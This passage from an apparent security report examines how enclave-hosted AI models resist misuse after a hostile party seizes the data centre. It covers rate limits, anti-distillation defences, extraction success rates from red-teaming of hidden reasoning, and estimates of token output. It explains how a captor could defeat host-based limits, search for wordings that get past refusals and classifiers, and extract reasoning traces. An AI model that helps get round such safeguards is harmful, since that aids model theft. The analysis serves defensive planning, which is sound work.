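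To get this statement, the user's computer passes the website's request to the enclave, together with the relevant timestamps of past actions. The timestamps sit in an ordinary database outside the enclave. A hash links each timestamp to the previous one, so the enclave can detect a missing or altered entry. A single hash summarizes all the lists, and the enclave saves it, protected by a monotonic counter. If the number of past actions is low enough, the enclave adds the new timestamp and signs the statement. The whole exchange took less than a quarter of a second in tests.

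CACTI gets the time from the website, whose operator wants the limit enforced. Nakatsuka and colleagues also rely on the monotonic counter to stop users from restoring an old database. Their prototype omitted the counter because their software toolkit did not support SGX's counters, but they expected that a finished product could easily add it. In a seizure, the developer would have to take the website's place and send the enclave a fresh time for every request. If the captor supplied the times instead, it could claim that a month had passed between two questions.

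STAR puts the enclave on the server and limits each user without revealing to the service who the user is. Akama, Nakatsuka and colleagues (2026), in *STAR*, published in October 2026, give AI services that handle sensitive topics as one possible use. In the default setting, a user may make 100 requests per minute. With each request, the user sends an encrypted credential, the current time window and a number from 0 to 99. The enclave checks that the number is in range and computes

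*h* = Hash(time window, number, user ID).

The service keeps a list of the values of *h* it has seen, rejects repeats, and clears the list at the end of the minute. One processor core can handle about 13,900 requests per second.

The list is outside the enclave because if the enclave kept a separate counter for each user, the service could recognize a user by watching which part of memory the enclave accessed. But this means the service itself enforces the limit. Akama and colleagues consider users who try to exceed the limit and services that try to identify users, but not a service that wants to break its own limit. A captor could accept repeated values or clear the list early.

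A developer worried about a seizure can keep one total query count for the whole enclave in protected memory and doesn't need a separate limit for each user. A single total also avoids keeping individual records that could reveal who is asking.

### Why a restart doesn't reset the limit

For most applications, a count kept in memory is a poor limit because a restart sets it back to zero. But restarting an enclave that holds a seized model also erases the decrypted weights, so the captor can't reset the count and keep using the model unless the developer releases the key again. This is an inference from how enclaves and keys work, and none of the papers above tests it on a language model. It also depends on several conditions.

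The first is that the enclave must never save the weights or their key in a form that it can reopen by itself, which MLCapsule does. Otherwise, the captor could restart the enclave with a count of zero or, on SGX, start several copies on the same machine, each with its own count. The developer can prevent both by writing serving code that keeps the key only in protected memory, and attestation will show that the approved code is running.

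Snapshots are harder to rule out. Cloud companies routinely save ordinary virtual machines to disk and resume them later, or migrate them to another server while they run. If a captor could repeatedly resume the same snapshot of a confidential virtual machine, even without being able to read it, the old count would return each time with the weights still loaded. If a migration left the original running, the captor would have two models with separate counts. SGX prevents running memory from being copied, but Briongos and colleagues did not study confidential virtual machines, so their result doesn't settle the question for a large model.

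GPUs complicate this further because they hold most of the model in their own memory. A snapshot of the CPU part alone might contain the count and the key but not the loaded weights. Once the GPUs have loaded the model, the serving code could reduce the risk by erasing the key and any weights left in CPU memory. The developer would still need to know whether its combination of CPU and GPU lets the host resume an old state. If the platform allows snapshots or migration, the safest course is to disable them and have the key service check that they are disabled before it releases the key.

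The number of enclaves matters too, because each has its own token allowance. An operator that expected a takeover could start extra enclaves beforehand and leave them idle until it needed them. The developer can limit this by restricting how many keys it releases to a site.

Several enclaves could keep a shared count instead. ROTE uses a group of enclaves on different machines to protect each other's state. Briongos and Soriente note that the group can be cloned while it starts up, so ROTE relies on a trusted administrator at that stage. The captor could also split the network between the enclaves. Each part would then have to stop or risk using the same remaining tokens as the others. Giving each enclave a fixed share in advance avoids this problem, though a busy enclave could run out while another still had tokens left.

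Until the developer learns of the seizure, the captor can restart a node and receive the key as usual, and the rate-limit count starts over. A key service that tracks restarts could refuse to release another key until the site explains them.

### Three limits on one node

Suppose a node can produce 600,000 tokens per minute at full speed, and the developer wants to restrict it. The developer could set a limit of 60,000 tokens per minute in the host's load balancer, which distributes requests among the nodes, or in the serving code, which would then need a clock. Alternatively, the developer could have the serving code stop permanently after a billion tokens. These figures are invented, and the table assumes that the captor runs the node for 30 days without a restart.

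| Limit | What it relies on | Most the captor can get in 30 days |
|---|---|---|
| 60,000 tokens per minute, in the load balancer | The host's cooperation | 25.9 billion tokens |
| 60,000 tokens per minute, in the serving code, with the host's clock | The host's clock | 25.9 billion tokens |
| The same, with a protected cycle counter | Hardware that measures elapsed time correctly | 2.6 billion tokens |
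| One billion tokens in total, counted in protected memory | Running memory that the host cannot restore or copy | 1 billion tokens |

The captor can bypass the load balancer's limit by sending requests directly to the enclave. The limit in the serving code is harder to avoid, but it is no more effective if the host supplies the clock. The captor can then use the node at full speed by making the clock run ten times too fast.

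A protected cycle counter makes the per-minute limit work, but without a lifetime count the model never stops, and after 12 days the captor has received more than the billion tokens that the count would allow. With the lifetime count alone, the captor could use up the billion tokens in about 28 hours and would then get nothing more. Adding the per-minute limit is still useful when the developer doesn't yet know of the seizure and might renew the allowance. The billion tokens would then last at least 11 days, giving the developer more time to notice that something was wrong before the captor needed another permit.

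## Which defenses against distillation still work when the host is the attacker?

A rate limit caps how many tokens the captor gets, but it doesn't make them less useful for training a student model. Companies that sell access to their models over an ordinary API already use other defenses against distillation. Some depend on the developer seeing who sends which requests, and these stop working as soon as a captor cuts the developer off. Others can run inside the enclave with the model, so they keep working after a seizure, but the developer can no longer update them.

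### Defenses that need the developer

OpenAI described its protections against adversarial distillation (distillation without the developer's permission) in a post on November 20, 2026. According to OKDIARIO's *OpenAI dice que intentan copiar el razonamiento interno de sus modelos*, OpenAI checks each request and answer, and also looks for coordinated campaigns in how accounts behave. It acts against the whole network when it confirms a violation, and passes identifying details to other model providers. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Strengthens AI Model Safeguards Against Unauthorised Attacks* reported that OpenAI took such action against thousands to tens of thousands of accounts every week during 2026.

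After one campaign in July, OpenAI banned or restricted fraudulent accounts, tightened signup controls and expanded monitoring for related networks, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI says it disrupted large-scale effort to copy its AI model capabilities*. It also worked with outside companies whose services had carried some of the traffic, according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI says actors linked to China-based Moonshot AI spearheaded a campaign*.

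A captor that sends prompts straight to the enclave avoids all of these defenses because it needs no account that anyone could ban, and no other company sees its traffic.

*Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning* (Javaheri, Panfilov and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes defenses that treat each response separately from "batch-level" defenses that examine many related requests together. It describes batch-level defenses as more promising, though the existing ones seem to detect campaigns only after the fact, partly because attackers spread their requests over many accounts.

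An enclave could run its own batch-level detector, as MLCapsule did for image classifiers. The detector could treat everything the enclave receives as one batch, so spreading queries over several accounts would not help the captor. But the captor could still divide its queries among several nodes, and before a seizure the detector would have to work on the mixed traffic of many honest customers.

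| Defense | How it hinders a distiller | After the developer is cut off |
|---|---|---|
| Account bans and identity checks | The distiller has to keep finding new accounts | Stops |
| Monitoring of usage across accounts | The developer can find and close a whole network | Stops, unless the enclave runs its own detector |
| Sharing between companies | A distiller banned by one provider is easier for others to spot | Stops |
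| Trained refusals | The model declines to reveal its reasoning or to answer on certain subjects | Continues without updates |
| Input and output classifiers | Separate checks block suspicious prompts and leaked reasoning | Continues without updates |
| Hidden reasoning | The student sees the answer but not the steps | Continues |
| Withheld logits | The student sees the chosen token but not the scores of the others | Continues |
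| Altered outputs | Training on the answers helps the student less | Continues without updates |

The lower five rows apply only if the defense is part of the measured serving code or the model itself, because the captor can bypass anything that runs on ordinary servers in front of the enclave. A model hosted elsewhere doesn't automatically keep its protections. According to Tom's Hardware, as of September 2026 OpenAI still had to ensure that partner-hosted copies of its models had the same protections as its own service.

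### Hiding the reasoning and the scores

Current models write a reasoning trace before answering a hard question, and the trace is often much longer than the answer. Distillers want these traces because a student model trained on them learns from every step of a solution rather than only the final answer. The *Issue Brief* (2026) from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for frontier AI developers, calls traces a prime target.

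The serving code can leave the reasoning trace out of its output. This defense does not have to recognize an attack, so it is less likely to become outdated than a classifier. However, some services send the customer an encrypted trace to return with the next request, so that the provider does not have to store it. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign* reported that operators had recovered protected reasoning without breaking its encryption. An enclave at a site that might be seized could avoid the problem by keeping traces in protected memory and deleting them when the conversation ends. This would use memory and tie each conversation to one node.

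Most providers also return a summary of the model's reasoning so that customers can follow it. To test how much these summaries reveal, Javaheri and colleagues had a weak model expand the summaries and answers into approximate reasoning traces, and trained a student model on the result. They then continued with reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts many problems and training makes its correct answers more likely.

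In their main test, Javaheri and colleagues used a student with 3 billion weights and an open teacher with 14 billion, so they had the teacher's full traces for comparison. Just after distillation, the student trained on expanded summaries did worse than one trained on the full traces. After reinforcement learning, the two performed essentially the same on two sets of hard mathematics problems. The results were similar with summaries from two commercial models, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5 mini. The researchers trained only small students and tested only mathematics, so a large student learning to write software might depend more on the exact traces. OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation* argues that traces can contain information the final answer leaves out, and OpenAI's own student-training study found some advantage in having them.

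A developer worried about a seizure could leave out the summaries too, though customers would find it harder to check the model's work. But the developer can't remove reasoning that belongs in the answer. A mathematician who asks for a proof needs all of its steps, and so does someone who wants to train a student model on proofs.

Withholding logits makes each token less informative, because the student learns only which token the teacher chose, not how it rated the alternatives. The captor could estimate those ratings by asking the same question many times and counting how often each token appears, but that would use up its token budget. Distillation doesn't require logits in any case. Javaheri and colleagues trained on the generated text alone, which they describe as common practice. Withholding logits does little harm to most customers and closes off a known way to recover part of the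 weights.

Neither measure helps when the useful output is a judgment. The Frontier Model Forum lists grading and critique among the things distillers ask for. A captor could have the student attempt a task, ask the seized model to score the attempt, and use the score as the reward in reinforcement learning. The captor needs only the score for this, and paying customers also have good reasons to ask for scores.

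### Refusals and classifiers

Someone may still persuade a model to copy its hidden reasoning into its answer. OpenAI therefore trains its models to recognize and decline such requests while still explaining their answers normally. As a backup, input classifiers separate from the main model check the prompt for extraction attempts. Output classifiers check the answer, including any data the model sends to other software, for leaked reasoning, according to OKDIARIO.

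Classifiers do little against ordinary questions. A distiller who asks for the solution to a physics problem sends the same prompt as a student doing homework, and the Frontier Model Forum notes that every distillation method it lists also has harmless uses. A captor that needs only final answers can get them without triggering the classifiers.

Refusals work better when they cover a whole subject, because a student can't learn from answers that the teacher never gives. Javaheri and colleagues cite a report by Anthropic that its safeguards against cybersecurity questions had foiled an attempt to distill cybersecurity skills from Claude Fable 5. Such refusals also deny lawful customers answers on the subject. The protection may also be incomplete, since OpenAI warns that a student trained on harmless programming work may learn skills that carry over to cyberattacks.

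### How often attackers recovered the hidden reasoning

OpenAI tested its extraction defenses internally with automated red-teaming, in which other AI models play the attacker. The attackers could adapt their prompts to the target's responses but could not see inside the target. The published rates are averages across six attacker models, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 公布反蒸馏防护进展*. OpenAI compared GPT-6 Astra under its original safeguards with GPT-6.2 Astra, released on November 17, 2026, under updated ones. The attackers' success rate fell from 54.0% to 0.2% when they tried to extract reasoning from an earlier request, and from 22.9% to 0.9% when they tried to extract it from the current request.

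On an ordinary service, a success rate of 0.2% leaves an attacker with little, because it may lose its accounts after a few hundred failures. A captor can keep trying. Suppose that each attempt is independent of the others and succeeds with probability *p*. Then *N* attempts yield *N* × *p* traces on average:

| Target | Safeguards | Success rate | Expected traces from one million attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
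| Earlier request | Original | 54.0% | 540,000 |
| Earlier request | Updated | 0.2% | 2,000 |
| Current request | Original | 22.9% | 229,000 |
| Current request | Updated | 0.9% | 9,000 |

At a success rate of 0.2% per attempt, the captor has an 86% chance of succeeding at least once in 1,000 attempts (1 − 0.998^1000 ≈ 0.86). It would probably prefer to attack the current request, which yields more than four times as many traces under the updated safeguards.

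The independence assumption is almost certainly wrong, and the estimate could be too high or too low as a result. If the successes came from a few unusual questions, a captor with other questions might get nothing. If they came from a few effective wordings, the captor could reuse those wordings and get far more than 2,000 traces. Automated attackers in a company's own test also may not represent a state's specialists with months to work.

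The updated rates reflect all the protections together, including limits in OpenAI's API on reusing reasoning across sessions, models and organizations. A seized enclave would match those rates only if its serving code imposed equivalent limits.

Failed attempts use up tokens. If each attempt took 5,000 output tokens (an invented figure), a budget of one billion tokens would allow 200,000 attempts. At a 0.9% success rate, those would yield about 1,800 traces. The captor would have to weigh those traces against the ordinary answers it could have collected with the same tokens.

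### Safeguards that nobody can update

Attacks on a live service succeed less often over time because the developer keeps repairing it. In an update on its work with American and British government testers, OpenAI said that the UK AI Security Institute had sent it more than a dozen detailed vulnerability reports. Some led to product changes, some to better policy enforcement, and some to further classifier training. A new model can also be weaker than its predecessor in places. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, by the blogger thezvi, quotes OpenAI's system card, the safety document published with a model. According to the card, OpenAI adjusted the refusals of both new models after it saw their resistance to manipulation decline.

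A seized enclave keeps the safeguards it had on the day of the seizure. OpenAI says it is applying some of the GPT-6.2 improvements to GPT-6 Astra. An enclave seized while running GPT-6 Astra with its original safeguards would never receive those improvements, so the 54.0% rate would still apply.

The captor can also learn from failed attempts. On a live service, a distiller that finds an effective wording has to use it sparingly, because heavy use attracts attention and leads to a fix. In a seized enclave, the wording works until the machine stops, so the captor can spend weeks finding one reliable wording and then use it for every question it cares about. The success rate per attempt measured at the start would greatly understate what the captor could extract later.

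Developers can make the search harder in advance. If the classifiers' weights are stored unencrypted in the program image, the captor can copy them and test prompts against them elsewhere without using its token budget. Encrypting them together with the model's weights prevents this. The serving code can also return the same brief refusal whichever check blocked the request, so the captor learns less from each failure.

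The enclave could also impose its own ban. The serving code would keep a count in protected memory of the extraction attempts it detected, and would stop the model when the count reached a limit, say 1,000, until the developer signed a reset. If every failure were detected, a captor with a 0.9% success rate would have about nine traces when the model stopped. But some failures would go undetected, and a captor that asked only ordinary questions would rarely add to the count. Honest customers would occasionally set off false alarms, and a single malicious customer could shut the model down for everyone. Nobody appears to have measured how such a limit would perform, so these figures are only illustrative.

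### Answers designed to be poor training data

Researchers have also tried to let a model answer normally while making its text less useful to a student. Savani, Trockman and colleagues (2025), in *Antidistillation Sampling*, change how the teacher chooses each token. The developer doesn't know which student a distiller will train, so the method uses a small stand-in model, the proxy:

1. The developer chooses a task, such as mathematics, and computes the direction in which a small change to the proxy's weights would most increase its error on that task.
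2. It makes a second copy of the proxy and moves that copy's weights a tiny distance *ε* in this direction, so that the copy is slightly worse at the task.
3. While the teacher writes, both copies assign a probability to every possible next token.
4. The serving code compares the two probabilities and favors tokens that the worse copy rates higher.

For each candidate token, the comparison is

*Δ* = [log *p*(worse copy) − log *p*(proxy)] / *ε*.

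A positive *Δ* means that training on the token would push the proxy toward more errors. The serving code then draws the next token with a probability proportional to

exp(log *p*(teacher) / *τ* + *λΔ*),

where *τ* is the temperature, which sets how random the choice is, and *λ* sets how strongly the method interferes. With *λ* = 0, the teacher writes as usual.

Savani and colleagues used a teacher with 7 billion weights and a proxy and a student with 3 billion each, from different model families. The teacher could still solve about 70% of mathematics problems when training on its traces made the student worse. When they instead made the teacher's text more random by raising the temperature, its accuracy had to fall to 20% for the same effect. Besides lowering the teacher's accuracy, their method requires the enclave to run both copies of the proxy for every token.

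Later methods change the trace after the teacher has written it. *Antidistillation Sampling* needs the teacher's token probabilities, but *Protecting Language Models Against Unauthorized Distillation through Trace Rewriting* (2026) works on finished text. Students trained on its rewritten traces fell to about 10% on MMLU-Pro, a test of general knowledge, which is close to guessing. A variant that replaced only 30 tokens per trace had limited effect, whereas the stronger method changed more than 100 on average in one set of experiments.

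A distiller who notices altered text can discard or repair it, and large changes are easier to notice. *Hiding in Plain Sight* (2026) therefore alters only a few influential parts of each trace and tries to keep the whole coherent. Altered traces can also be hard for honest users to follow, even when they reach the right answer. *Conflict-Aware Logit Adapters for Utility-Preserving Anti-Distillation* (2026) argues that researchers should test whether altered traces remain fluent and usable, as well as whether the teacher's answers are correct.

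#### What further training does to the defense

Javaheri and colleagues object that the earlier studies they know of, including Savani and colleagues', measured the student immediately after distillation, while a capable attacker would go on to train it with reinforcement learning. They therefore distilled a small student from a teacher that used antidistillation sampling at three strengths, which reduced the teacher's performance by 10%, 30% and 86%.

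All three strengths hurt the student at first. After reinforcement learning, the students from the two milder settings nearly caught up with one trained on unaltered traces. They also did better than a student trained with reinforcement learning but no distillation, so even the altered traces were worth collecting. Only the strongest setting did lasting damage, which Javaheri and colleagues attribute to the teacher having become very bad. They think even a 10% loss would probably be too much for a commercial service.

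The proposed explanation depends on the difference between answering correctly on the first attempt and answering correctly at least once in many attempts. Distillation mostly improves the second because the student begins to try solutions it would otherwise almost never try, although the student also makes mistakes. Reinforcement learning then makes the successful solutions more frequent. An altered trace can still teach the student a useful approach, even if the student uses it badly at first.

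They also expect subtle alterations to fail when someone rephrases the text, as hidden watermarks in AI-written text often do. A captor could rephrase the answers with its own model. To use reinforcement learning, it would need problems whose answers it can check and computing power outside the seized nodes, because wiping a node for training would erase the frontier model. Altered outputs would affect a captor more if it lacked those resources. The experiment tested only one method on a very small student, so it does not show how well rewritten traces would survive the same treatment.

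If an enclave's serving code already hides the traces, it can alter only the final answers and summaries, where errors directly harm customers. The code also can't distinguish an honest customer from a captor with the customer's key, so it would have to give everyone worse answers from the first day. The developer could have the enclave alter its answers only after a signed permit expires, but an enclave that can detect the expiry can also stop answering, which leaves the captor with nothing to rephrase or retrain on.

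## How much output could a seized facility produce, compared with known distillation campaigns?

If nothing in the serving code stops the model after a seizure, the captor can collect answers until the machines fail. The number of output tokens it gets is roughly

*T* = *N* × *r* × *t* × (1 − *c*),

where *N* is the number of nodes (servers with eight GPUs each), *r* is the number of output tokens a node produces per second, *t* is the running time in seconds, and *c* is the share of its speed that a node loses in confidential mode. There are no public measurements from a seized facility, so *r* and *c* have to come from ordinary services and from benchmarks of open models.

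### How fast a node produces text

The Chinese company DeepSeek reported in its *open infra index* that its V3 and R1 models produced about 14,800 output tokens per second on each node of eight H800 GPUs in February 2025. At that rate, a node produces about 1.28 billion tokens per day.

The rate covers only the nodes that generate answers, because DeepSeek uses separate nodes to process prompts. *DeepSeek-V3 / R1 Reasoning System Overview* (2025), an unofficial English version of the company's account, reports that over one day the service used an average of 226.75 nodes to process 608 billion input tokens and generate 168 billion output tokens. That is 0.74 billion output tokens per day for each node, counting both kinds. A captor with short prompts would need a smaller share of its nodes to process them. With 500-token prompts and 2,000-token answers, about one node in ten could process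 all the prompts at DeepSeek's speeds.

DeepSeek's speed also depends on linking many nodes. V3 is a mixture-of-experts model, in which each token uses only some of the separate blocks of weights, called experts, in each layer (8 of 256 in V3). Aleph Alpha's *DeepSeek Inference Theoretical Model* (2025) explains that such a model needs many simultaneous requests to run efficiently, and that one node lacks the memory for them. DeepSeek therefore spreads the experts over 18 nodes that generate answers together.

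LMSYS's *Deploying DeepSeek with PD Disaggregation and Large-Scale Expert Parallelism* (2025) shows how much linking nodes can increase the output of each one. The SGLang team, which develops open-source serving software, ran V3 on H100 GPUs. Each of nine linked nodes produced 22,282 tokens per second, 5.2 times as many as a node working in a pair. Another open-source project, vLLM, reported 2,200 tokens per second per H200 GPU across several nodes, or 17,600 per node.

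| Setup | Output tokens per second per eight GPUs | Billions of tokens per day |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek's service, writing nodes only | 14,800 | 1.28 |
| DeepSeek's service, all nodes | about 8,600 | 0.74 |
| LMSYS, nine linked H100 nodes | 22,282 | 1.93 |
| LMSYS, H100 nodes in pairs | about 4,300 | 0.37 |
| vLLM, linked H200 nodes | 17,600 | 1.52 |

Newer GPUs are faster, but their published rates are hard to compare. Wccftech's *NVIDIA Beats Everyone To DeepSeek V4 With Day-0 Blackwell Support* reports that NVIDIA showed almost 3,500 tokens per second per GPU for DeepSeek V4, a model with 1.6 trillion weights, but it is unclear whether this counts only output. SemiAnalysis' *Running DeepSeek V4 Pro on B300* (2026) gives a peak of 97,619 tokens per second per GPU on programming tasks. This appears to include the input, which is far longer than the output in such tasks. Wccftech's *Here's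 How NVIDIA Blackwell Ultra Is Dominating Long Context DeepSeek Workloads* reports a peak of only 226 tokens per second per GPU for the same generation of GPUs in a test with very long prompts, which slow output sharply.

### What confidential mode costs

*Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) tests the same models on one server with eight B200 GPUs, with confidential mode on and off, and traces the slowdown to two causes. The CPU sends instructions to the GPUs through an encrypted channel, which adds about 12 microseconds to each one. The GPUs also encrypt the data they exchange with each other, which makes those transfers 10 to 18% slower. The arithmetic itself runs at almost full speed.

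The largest set of tests used MiniMax-M2.7, a mixture-of-experts model with 229 billion weights. With 128 simultaneous requests, the node produced 5,717 output tokens per second in confidential mode and 6,042 without it, a loss of 5.4%. With 32 simultaneous requests, the loss fell from 14.4% for answers of 256 tokens to 1.1% for answers of 2,048. A captor collecting long answers as training data would see a loss near the low end of that range.

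The choice of serving software made a much bigger difference. On a single GPU, standard software lost 34 to 39% of its speed in confidential mode, while a version adapted to that mode lost under 1% on another model. The captor can't change the serving code, so the model's speed after the seizure depends on how well the developer tuned that code beforehand.

Asad and Grunseid work for Confidential.ai, a vendor with an interest in a low figure, but other tests on older GPUs also found moderate losses of speed. *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX* (Wang, Waqas and Smith, 2026) reports gaps of 17.7% and 21.1% for two models on a single GPU. Those percentages are relative to the slower, confidential speed; relative to the normal speed, the losses are 15.0% and 17.5%. *Confidential LLM Inference* (Chrapek, Copik and colleagues, 2025) found losses of 4 to 8% on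 the H100, which shrank with more simultaneous requests and longer inputs. *EnclaveX* (2026) describes the same pattern on the H200.

None of these tests covers a model spread over several nodes, which is how DeepSeek reaches 14,800 tokens per second. Confidential mode blocks direct transfers between a GPU's memory and the network, so the data have to pass through the CPU on an encrypted path that carries about 10 gigabytes per second for each GPU. A common network link carries 50 gigabytes per second, according to SemiAnalysis' *GB300 NVL72 vs GB200 NVL72 Inference Performance & Perf per Dollar* (2026). Enclaves on current hardware may therefore be unable to match DeepSeek's rate.

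A single confidential node can probably produce more than 5,717 tokens per second. Output still rose by 45% when Asad and Grunseid doubled the number of simultaneous requests from 64 to 128, the most they tested. LMSYS ran about 2,000 requests at once on each node. Its users waited two to five seconds for the first token, but that delay wouldn't bother a captor collecting training data.

### A worked example

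Suppose a captor runs a facility's 100 nodes for 30 days. At DeepSeek's rate of 1.28 billion tokens per node per day, they would produce 3.84 trillion tokens. A 5% loss to confidential mode would reduce this to about 3.65 trillion.

The total would be 1.5 trillion tokens at the rate that Asad and Grunseid measured in confidential mode, about 0.49 billion tokens per node-day. Their model is smaller than DeepSeek's, and a frontier model may well be larger than either, so a real facility could produce less. Uncertainty about *r* therefore changes the result far more than uncertainty about *c*, unless the developer used badly adapted software.

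If the model reasons before it answers and the serving code hides the reasoning trace, the captor receives only part of this output. If the model generated 8,000 hidden tokens for every 2,000 visible ones, the captor could read 730 billion of the 3.65 trillion tokens.

### The campaigns on record

Almost everything public about the size of distillation campaigns comes from the companies and governments that make the accusations. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026) accused three Chinese AI companies of generating over 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. It attributed over 150,000 exchanges to DeepSeek, over 3.4 million to Moonshot and over 13 million to MiniMax. Anthropic based the attributions on IP addresses, request metadata and, in some cases, what other companies had seen on their own platforms.

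In June, Anthropic accused Alibaba of a larger campaign in a letter that Reuters saw. Anthropic counted more than 28.8 million exchanges through almost 25,000 accounts between April 22 and June 5 (Freifeld, 2026, *Anthropic says Alibaba illicitly extracted Claude AI model capabilities*).

OpenAI reported much smaller numbers for the July 2026 campaign to extract its models' hidden reasoning. It observed 16,000 requests from more than 4,000 users on July 24 and 25, and found related activity among more than 15,000 users, according to the news agency ANI. OpenAI attributed a core group to people associated with Moonshot but was unsure whether a single actor was behind all the activity. The 16,000 requests cover only two days and one pattern of prompts, so they don't measure the whole campaign.

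Earlier, OpenAI told a US House committee that DeepSeek employees wrote code to automatically collect the outputs of American models, according to Just Security.

Three US security agencies, the NSA, CISA and FBI, made the broadest accusation in a joint September advisory, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026). They accused DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI of extracting "billions of tokens across millions of exchanges/requests" since at least late 2024, probably with the Chinese government's awareness, and called distillation the core of these companies' development strategy.

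Some of the advisory's details cannot be right. It says DeepSeek used GPT-5, among other models, to train V3 and R1 between late 2024 and mid-2025. OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, months after R1 came out. The error makes the advisory's lists of models a poor guide to which companies copied which models, but it doesn't refute the wider accusation.

#### The denials

China's government rejected the advisory the next day. Foreign ministry spokesperson Mao Ning called the accusations unfounded and attributed China's progress in AI to its own technological strength, according to National Herald's *US-China AI race heats up over alleged model 'distillation'*. *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* (Chen and Li, 2026), in the state-run *Global Times*, reported that the Commerce Ministry described distillation as a neutral technique that developers everywhere use,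 including American ones, and threatened countermeasures if Washington used distillation as a pretext to act against Chinese companies. Beijing had made a similar charge against American companies in July, according to AFP's *Beijing Accuses US AI Firms of Training Models on Chinese Examples* (2026).

The companies have mostly let the government respond. DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot and Z.AI did not immediately reply when reporters asked about the advisory, according to National Herald. Some outside researchers doubt the claim about Moonshot, saying they saw no evidence that it had distilled its Kimi K3 model from an American one (Shen, 2026, *AI experts blast US claims of 'IP theft' by Moonshot's Kimi K3*).

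### From exchanges to node-days

Anthropic counts exchanges rather than tokens, so a comparison with a seized facility needs an assumption about their length. The agencies' phrase about billions of tokens and millions of exchanges suggests something in the thousands of tokens per exchange, though it is very loose and may include the input. At 2,000 output tokens per exchange and 1.28 billion tokens per node-day, the campaigns compare as follows:

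| Campaign, as the accuser describes it | Exchanges | Output tokens | Equivalent on one node |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek (Anthropic) | 150,000 | 0.3 billion | 6 hours |
| Moonshot (Anthropic) | 3.4 million | 6.8 billion | 5 days |
| MiniMax (Anthropic) | 13 million | 26 billion | 20 days |
| Alibaba (Anthropic) | 28.8 million | 57.6 billion | 45 days |
| July 24 and 25 only (OpenAI) | 16,000 | 0.03 billion | 36 minutes |

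The 16 million exchanges Anthropic described in February come to 32 billion tokens, which one node would produce in 25 days. The 100-node facility would produce that many in six hours. Alibaba's alleged campaign lasted 45 days, so under these assumptions its almost 25,000 accounts obtained about as much as a single seized node would have produced in the same time.

The figure of 2,000 tokens could easily be too high or too low. Anthropic says MiniMax and Moonshot wanted Claude's skill at agentic work, in which the model uses other software and completes a task over many steps. Each step may be a separate exchange with a short output. But a hard mathematics problem can take tens of thousands of tokens, most of them in the reasoning trace.

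| Output tokens per exchange | 16 million exchanges | 28.8 million exchanges |
|---|---|---|
| 500 | 6 node-days | 11 node-days |
| 2,000 | 25 node-days | 45 node-days |
| 10,000 | 125 node-days | 225 node-days |
| 50,000 | 625 node-days | 1,125 node-days |

Even at 50,000 tokens per exchange and the slower rate of 0.49 billion tokens per node-day, 100 nodes would match the February total in a little over two weeks. Under any of these assumptions, a medium-sized facility could exceed the known campaigns within weeks, as long as the machines keep running. This comparison covers only the amount of text. Whether the campaigns improved the accused companies' models is disputed.

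A campaign through an ordinary API has one advantage over a seizure because it can switch to new models as the developer releases them, while a captor can only query the model it seized. When Anthropic released a new Claude during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half of its traffic to the new model within 24 hours.

### What slows a captor in practice

#### Power and repairs

The amount of power needed is unlikely to limit output. In one of Asad and Grunseid's confidential tests, a B200 drew up to 712 watts. The 800 GPUs in the example would need a little over half a megawatt, plus power for cooling and other equipment. This is about a thousandth of the power of the Abu Dhabi campus's first phase. But the supply must be uninterrupted, because the captor cannot restart the model. If an outage hit all 100 nodes after ten days, the month's output would fall by two thirds.

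Spare parts help with only some repairs. Technicians can often change a fan or a power supply while a server runs, but a GPU that fails loses its part of the decrypted weights, and loading them onto a replacement would require the key again.

Restarting also fixes smaller faults. Asad and Grunseid found that earlier programs sometimes left a confidential GPU running more slowly while it appeared fully busy, so they rebooted the server between tests. They describe this as a problem for benchmarks rather than for deployed services. If it happened on a seized node, the captor would have to accept the lower speed.

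#### Nodes that fail for good

Suppose that each working node has a probability *p* of failing permanently on any given day. Over *d* days, *N* nodes then deliver on average

*N* × (1 − (1 − *p*)^*d*) / *p*

node-days. With *p* at 1%, which is an invented figure, 100 nodes would deliver about 2,600 node-days in 30 days instead of 3,000. Over 180 days they would deliver about 8,400 instead of 18,000. However long the captor waited, it would never get more than 10,000 on average.

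Linked nodes are more fragile. At the same failure rate, a group of 18 would lose its first node after about six days on average. DeepSeek's layout spreads 288 expert places per layer across 144 GPUs. These hold 256 different experts, so at least 224 exist on only one GPU. A failed node removes 16 of the 288 places, and the remaining nodes would have to load the missing experts from the encrypted files. If the serving code has erased the key, they cannot do this, and the whole group would probably stop.

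Over a long seizure, slower independent nodes could therefore be worth more to the captor than fast linked ones. At a failure rate of 1% per day, an independent node lasts 100 days on average and produces about 49 billion tokens at Asad and Grunseid's rate. A node in a linked group produces about 8 billion at DeepSeek's rate before the group stops. The two rates come from different models, so the comparison is rough. The captor can't choose between the layouts after the seizure, because switching means restarting the enclaves.

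#### Running out of good questions

3.65 trillion tokens is about 1.8 billion answers of 2,000 tokens each. The captor has to supply the questions, and most of the answers' value for training depends on them. Anthropic describes the prompts in the campaigns it detected as carefully crafted to extract particular abilities. A captor could have the seized model write more questions, or collect many different answers to each question and keep the best. Even with 64 answers per question, it would need nearly 30 million questions to keep 100 nodes busy for a month.

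Longer tasks generate the same number of tokens from fewer prompts. The operator could ask the model to write and test whole programs, but would then need other computers to run them and some way to check the results. An operator that had prepared its prompts and test systems before the takeover could use the nodes fully from the first day. One that seized the facility on short notice would probably waste much of its capacity at first, while nodes were already failing.

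## Can unlimited queries recover the weights themselves?

A captor with 100 nodes can ask far more questions than any customer could afford. If enough answers determined the model's weights, the captor could rebuild the model outside the enclave, and the hardware protection would only have delayed the theft.

### Copying the weights and copying the behavior

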